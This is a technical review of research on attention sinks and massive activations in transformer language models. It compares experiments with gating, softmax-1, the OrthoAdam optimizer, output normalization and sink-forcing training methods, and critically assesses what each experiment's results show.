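Without weight decay, the largest value more than tripled, while the sink rate fell and perplexity rose slightly. The larger value evidently didn't help the model, because the next block receives almost the same vector after normalization. RMSNorm reduces an entry of 0.2 to about 0.003 when another channel holds 3,818, and to 0.001 when that channel holds 12,275. Training to reduce prediction error therefore does little to favor one value over the other.

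The version with the largest values in the table used texts of 4,096 tokens but computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards. Its largest value was ten times the baseline's, and its sink rate fell to 13.0%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can use a sink to ignore distant tokens. In another run, which restricted the loss to positions 2,048 to 4,096, the sink rate was 1.2% and the largest value was 7,193.

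The sink rates in these runs are hard to interpret because the test texts were 64 tokens long and the training loss never covered the first 64 positions. The models might have strong sinks at position 2,000, where they did learn to predict. The experiment shows that very large activations can exist in a model with few sinks on short texts, but it does not show that short-context training produces sinks.

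The paper doesn't explain why the values grew so large. It may be because the models no longer had to predict anything at the first token. In ordinary training, late blocks must cancel the extreme value accurately for the model to predict the second token. Without a loss at the first token, training doesn't penalize cancellation errors there, which may let the value grow. This explanation would apply only if the largest value was at the first token, and the paper doesn't give its location.

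### Other feed-forward blocks and head sizes

The next table shows what happened when other blocks replaced the baseline's SwiGLU feed-forward block.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU, as in GPT-2 | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None; additional attention layers instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

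Extreme values don't depend on SwiGLU's quadratic form. A GELU block, which doesn't multiply two projections together, also produced values in the thousands within a single step. The linear and attention-only versions built up smaller values over several layers. Models can evidently reach extreme values in different ways, and the quadratic amplification in LLaMA and Qwen is an especially fast one.

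The sink rates do not follow the size of the values. The attention-only model had the smallest values in this comparison but the most sinks. GELU and SwiGLU gave similar maximum values and the same perplexity, but their sink rates differed by 23 percentage points.

The largest activations and the sink rate did rise together when the attention heads had more dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the total width of the attention block fixed and divided it into fewer, larger heads. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the sink rate was 11.0% and the largest activation was 1,205. With the baseline's 32 heads of 128 dimensions, the sink rate was 46.0% and the largest activation was 3,818. They attribute this to larger heads having more room to keep the sink token's key apart from all other keys. Perplexity also improved, from 10.7 to 10.1, so the larger heads may simply have helped the whole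 model learn better.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

A gate on an attention head's output can turn the head off without a sink. The per-channel gate in the first table reduced the sink rate to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, without raising perplexity. One gate per head had nearly the same effect. A single gate shared by all heads in a layer reduced the largest activation to 316 but left a sink rate of 31.2%, as expected if individual heads need to be off at different times.

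Gates that cannot respond to the current hidden state were much less effective. A gate with a fixed trained setting for each channel left a sink rate of 42.2% and a largest value of 1,922. The gates controlled only by position or by the token embedding, described in the discussion of delimiters, did little better. Extra multiplications alone therefore do not remove the extreme values, which favours the explanation that sinks serve to switch heads off.

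A rival explanation is that a gate might prevent extreme values by removing a signal that marks the first token, whether or not any head needs to do nothing. Li and colleagues found that in gated models, the gate values in an early layer rise with position. The gates thus reduce the attention output most at the start of a text and remove the first token's unusually high variance. This variance seems to help mark the first token for the feed-forward blocks.

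The position-dependent gate in the 7B runs is some evidence against this. It could have reduced the first token's output in the same way, but the extreme value and the sinks remained. But the trained gate may not have done this, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report its settings. Measuring the first token's variance in that model would help separate the two explanations.

### How much a single run can show

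Each version of the 7B model was trained only once, so we can't directly measure how much the figures vary by chance. For a rough guide, Li and colleagues trained a LLaMA-type model of 152 million parameters with four random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.011 in validation loss. The difference between perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0 is a difference in loss of 0.010, so it may well be chance. The drop from 10.1 to 9.8 with normalized block outputs is a difference of 0.030, which is more likely to be real. These comparisons assume that a 7B model varies about as much as a small one.

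Sink rates can vary a lot between similar models. Peng and colleagues trained two baselines of about 1.4 billion parameters with the same data, seed and learning rate. The only difference they list is that one model's feed-forward block was 9% wider. The sink rates were 36% and 54%. Differences of 10 or 15 points between single runs are therefore weak evidence, though a fall from 46.0% to 4.5% is hard to attribute to chance.

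The 7B models were also far from fully trained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues state a budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed step count and batch size amount to only 10 billion. When they doubled the training budget, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, while the largest value fell from 3,818 to 1,848. A design change could therefore alter how quickly sinks and extreme values develop without affecting the levels they eventually reach.

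They suggest that the sink rate indicates how well optimization is going, since poor learning rates lowered it. But in one of their runs, keeping the learning rate at its peak instead of reducing it raised the sink rate to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7.

### Softmax and the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax so that a head can assign less than its full attention:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

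The 1 in the denominator acts like an additional token with a score of zero and no value vector. If all real tokens have very low scores, their weights approach zero, and the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

They also changed the optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second. Each weight thus gets its own step size, which makes the individual channels matter in a way that they don't in plain gradient descent. The new method, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradient $g$ by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes the Adam step there and rotates the result back:

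$$\text{step} = Q^\top\,\text{Adam}(Q\,g)$$

Any weights that Adam would favour in the rotated coordinates correspond to a mixture of many weights in the original ones.

Kaul and colleagues measured outliers using kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values and about 768 when one entry dominates a vector of 768 channels. The table gives values averaged over the layers of GPT-2-type models with 130 million parameters.

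| Model | Largest value, first token | Largest value, other tokens | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 7,018 | 1,015 | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 1,134 | 968 | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 318 | 262 | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |

Softmax-1 reduced the first token's largest value by 84%, almost to the level of the other tokens, but hardly changed the outliers at those tokens. OrthoAdam greatly reduced the outliers at other tokens, but the first token still had a value of 4,285 and a high kurtosis. In this model, the extreme value at the first token therefore depends mainly on the softmax, and the outliers at other tokens depend mainly on the optimizer.

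Kaul and colleagues conclude instead that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated and need separate remedies. Their figures support this only for the persistent outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites their work as evidence that softmax-1 removes the attention sink but leaves massive activations in place. However, the values that remain are about equally large at all tokens.

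In a LLaMA-type model of the same size, the softmax change had a similar effect, but the optimizer change did not. Softmax-1 reduced the first token's largest value from 4,623 to 1,340, close to the 1,230 of the other tokens. OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing. With both changes, the values fell to about 160. In the largest GPT-2-type model, with 1.4 billion parameters, both changes together reduced the first token's largest value from 56,798 to 182, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

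Further runs show that RMSNorm's gains, as well as the optimizer, contribute to persistent outliers. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the kurtosis fell to 3.0 when RMSNorm had one gain for the whole vector, but was 381 when it had a separate gain for each channel, as in LLaMA. Separate gains presumably give individual channels a special role again, which OrthoAdam was meant to prevent.

Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no separate step size for each weight, had a kurtosis of 3 to 5, compared with 140 under Adam. They needed eight times as many training steps. All of these SGD models also used softmax-1, so it remains unclear whether an extreme value would form at the first token under SGD with an ordinary softmax. Training a model that way would be the most direct test of whether Adam is necessary for massive activations.

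Kaul and colleagues also tested why the sink is at position 0. They trained a GPT-2-type model in which every token could attend to all of the first ten. One of those ten still received most of the attention, but it was equally likely to be any of them. The softmax thus pushes heads toward having a sink, while the causal mask makes the first token its most likely position. They measured only attention in this run, so the result doesn't show whether the extreme activation moved with the sink.

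### Normalizing the output of each head

Li and colleagues removed the difference in length between the first token's attention output and later ones by normalizing the output $o_t^{(h)}$ of each head $h$ at each position $t$, before the output matrix combines the heads:

$$\hat o_t^{(h)} = \frac{o_t^{(h)}}{\text{RMS}\big(o_t^{(h)}\big)} \odot g$$

All heads share the trained gain $g$. The table shows averages and standard deviations over four seeds. The dominance ratio is the first token's largest entry divided by its average entry.

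| | Baseline | Head outputs normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 2.781 ± 0.011 | 2.742 ± 0.007 |
| First token's dominance ratio | 82.7 ± 8.1 | 33.7 ± 2.7 |

Sinks also became weaker. The difference in loss corresponds to a 4% lower perplexity and is several times the variation between seeds, so this is the best replicated of these training comparisons. However, the result comes from a small model, and Li and colleagues say the next step is to test models with billions of parameters.

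The dominance ratio fell by about 60% but remained high. The cone model of value vectors suggests that this is because normalization equalizes the length of the outputs but not their direction. The first token's output still points further from the common axis, so normalization only weakens the difference that the causal mask creates between the first token and later ones. Before normalization, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the first token's specific part is 8 times as large as that of a token that averages 64 value vectors. After normalization, it is about 4 times as large.

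It is less clear why the loss improved. The new step also makes the heads' influence more equal and puts a nonlinear operation between the value and output matrices. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* attributes the benefit of a similar step to the nonlinearity. The result shows that smaller outliers and better predictions can occur together, but not that the smaller outliers caused the improvement.

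Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, so that the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, also weakened the sinks and kept the dominance ratio low. However, that model learned more slowly than the baseline and ended with a higher loss, so removing outliers does not guarantee better training.

### Training methods that favour the sink

Peng and colleagues tried to help the model form its sink. In one method, they left out the training loss at the BOS token. The model can predict only how often each word begins a text from that position, and they argue that learning this interferes with forming the sink. In the other method, which they call force-sink masking, they reserved 16 of about 2,000 channels for the first token and the remaining channels for all other tokens:

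$$h_t \leftarrow \begin{cases} m \odot h_t & t = 0 \\ (1-m) \odot h_t & t > 0 \end{cases}$$

The model applies the mask $m$, which is 1 in the reserved channels and 0 elsewhere, before every normalization step. RMSNorm then divides a vector with 16 non-zero entries by its root mean square over all 2,048 channels, so those entries average about 11 before the gain. The next block receives a sparse vector that occurs only at position 0, much like the one a massive activation produces in a standard model.

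The models have about 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates. Their scores are average accuracies on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Sink rates at the three learning rates | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54%, 68%, 33% | 52.3, 53.4, 54.0 |
| No loss at the BOS token | 51%, 55%, 57% | 53.9, 53.9, 55.4 |
| Separate channels for the first token | 71%, 75%, 76% | 54.6, 55.4, 55.9 |
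| Gated attention | 1%, 1%, 1% | 54.6, 55.4, 56.0 |

Both methods improved the scores at every learning rate, and Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early is good for the model. The table fits this conclusion only in part. Gated attention produced almost no sinks but improved the scores as much as the method that produced the most. Among the baselines, the one with the fewest sinks had the best score. Leaving out the loss at the BOS token lowered the sink rate at two of the three learning rates and still helped. (With a stricter threshold of 40% of attention, this method raised the sink rate at all three, so it may have made fewer sinks that were stronger.)

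Their comparison of baselines trained with and without a BOS token gives another reason for doubt. After 20 billion training tokens, the sink rate was 36% with the BOS token and 10% without it. The model with far fewer sinks did no worse on the same five tests, averaging 53.8 against 53.5 for the other model.

Most of the gains also disappeared with longer training. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 billion tokens and tested the last three checkpoints. Their methods, alone and combined, changed the average score by between −1.0 and +0.3 points. They write that the methods consistently outperform the baseline, which is true on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that isn't included in the average. Gated attention also lost its advantage, and the gated model scored nearly the same as the baseline even though its sink rate was 2% and the baseline's was 86%.

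The method with separate channels produced more sinks than the baseline at all three learning rates, but the first token's vector was much shorter. An enormous value is apparently less necessary when the design makes the first token recognizable and keeps most of its channels empty.

### A stream reserved for the answer

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests whether extreme values arise because the residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. Its design has two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch stream $D$, while the protected stream $C$ only accumulates content, and by the end of training the model predicts from $C$ alone:

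$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

The trained gate $c_\ell$ controls how much is added after step $\ell$, and the trained map $P$ is initialized to the identity. If the double role caused outliers, $C$ should have none.

The table gives two measures for the models with 290 million parameters. The channel ratio is the largest channel's average magnitude divided by the median channel's. The concentration compares the largest channel's magnitude at the first token with its average over all tokens.

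| Stream | Channel ratio | Concentration on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Protected stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream $C$, stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected stream's outlier was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on adding content to $C$ increased the concentration further. The paper concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier in whichever stream it predicts from, which suggests it needs one there.

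A simpler explanation is that the outlier in $C$ is copied from $D$. If $P$ stays close to the identity, $C$ is a weighted sum of earlier states of $D$, so a channel that is persistently large in $D$ will also be large in $C$. The outlier was in channel 22 in both streams, as we would expect from copying. The penalty doesn't rule this out, because a sum of fewer states can resemble a single state of $D$ more closely. To test whether the model creates the outlier in $C$ because it serves a function, researchers could remove channel 22 from everything $D$ passes to $C$ and see whether another outlier appears.

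The standard model is also a poor example of the effect. Its concentration of 1.01 means that the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was a persistent outlier and not a massive activation. The 290-million-parameter model had a perplexity of about 56, worse than the 160-million-parameter version's 41, which suggests that it was not well trained. Each design was trained with one seed. The experiment shows that separating scratchpad and answer in this way does not by itself prevent a first-token outlier, but it provides little evidence about whether the outlier is useful.

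### Useful and dispensable

Zeroing the extreme activations ruins a trained LLaMA2-7B's performance, yet models trained with gates or softmax-1 learn just as well with much smaller activations. These findings are compatible because LLaMA2-7B's weights developed around its extreme activations and have no other way to serve the same function, while gates provide one from the start of training.

If a substitute for the extreme values makes them disappear, that can be evidence that they served the same function. Softmax-1 and context-dependent gates both let a head do nothing, and with either one the extreme value at the first token largely disappears. With gates that ignore context, it stays in the thousands. This pattern would be surprising if the extreme values were unrelated to letting heads do nothing. The argument isn't conclusive, because Li and colleagues found that gates also weaken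 the first token's mark.

The models with normalized block outputs and DynamicTanh had no new way to switch attention heads off, and they kept their sinks. They predicted as well as the baseline, with much smaller activations. Models can therefore form the sinks they need without activations in the thousands, although pre-norm models commonly use such large activations to do so.

A stricter test would keep the softmax, the pre-norm design and Adam, and add only a penalty on activations above, say, 50. If the model learned as well as the baseline and still formed sinks, such large activations would be unnecessary even in the standard design. If it learned worse, large activations would be useful to models that have no substitute for them. The test would need several seeds and a long training run, because sink rates differ between near-identical models and the early gains in Peng and colleagues'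 experiments did not last.
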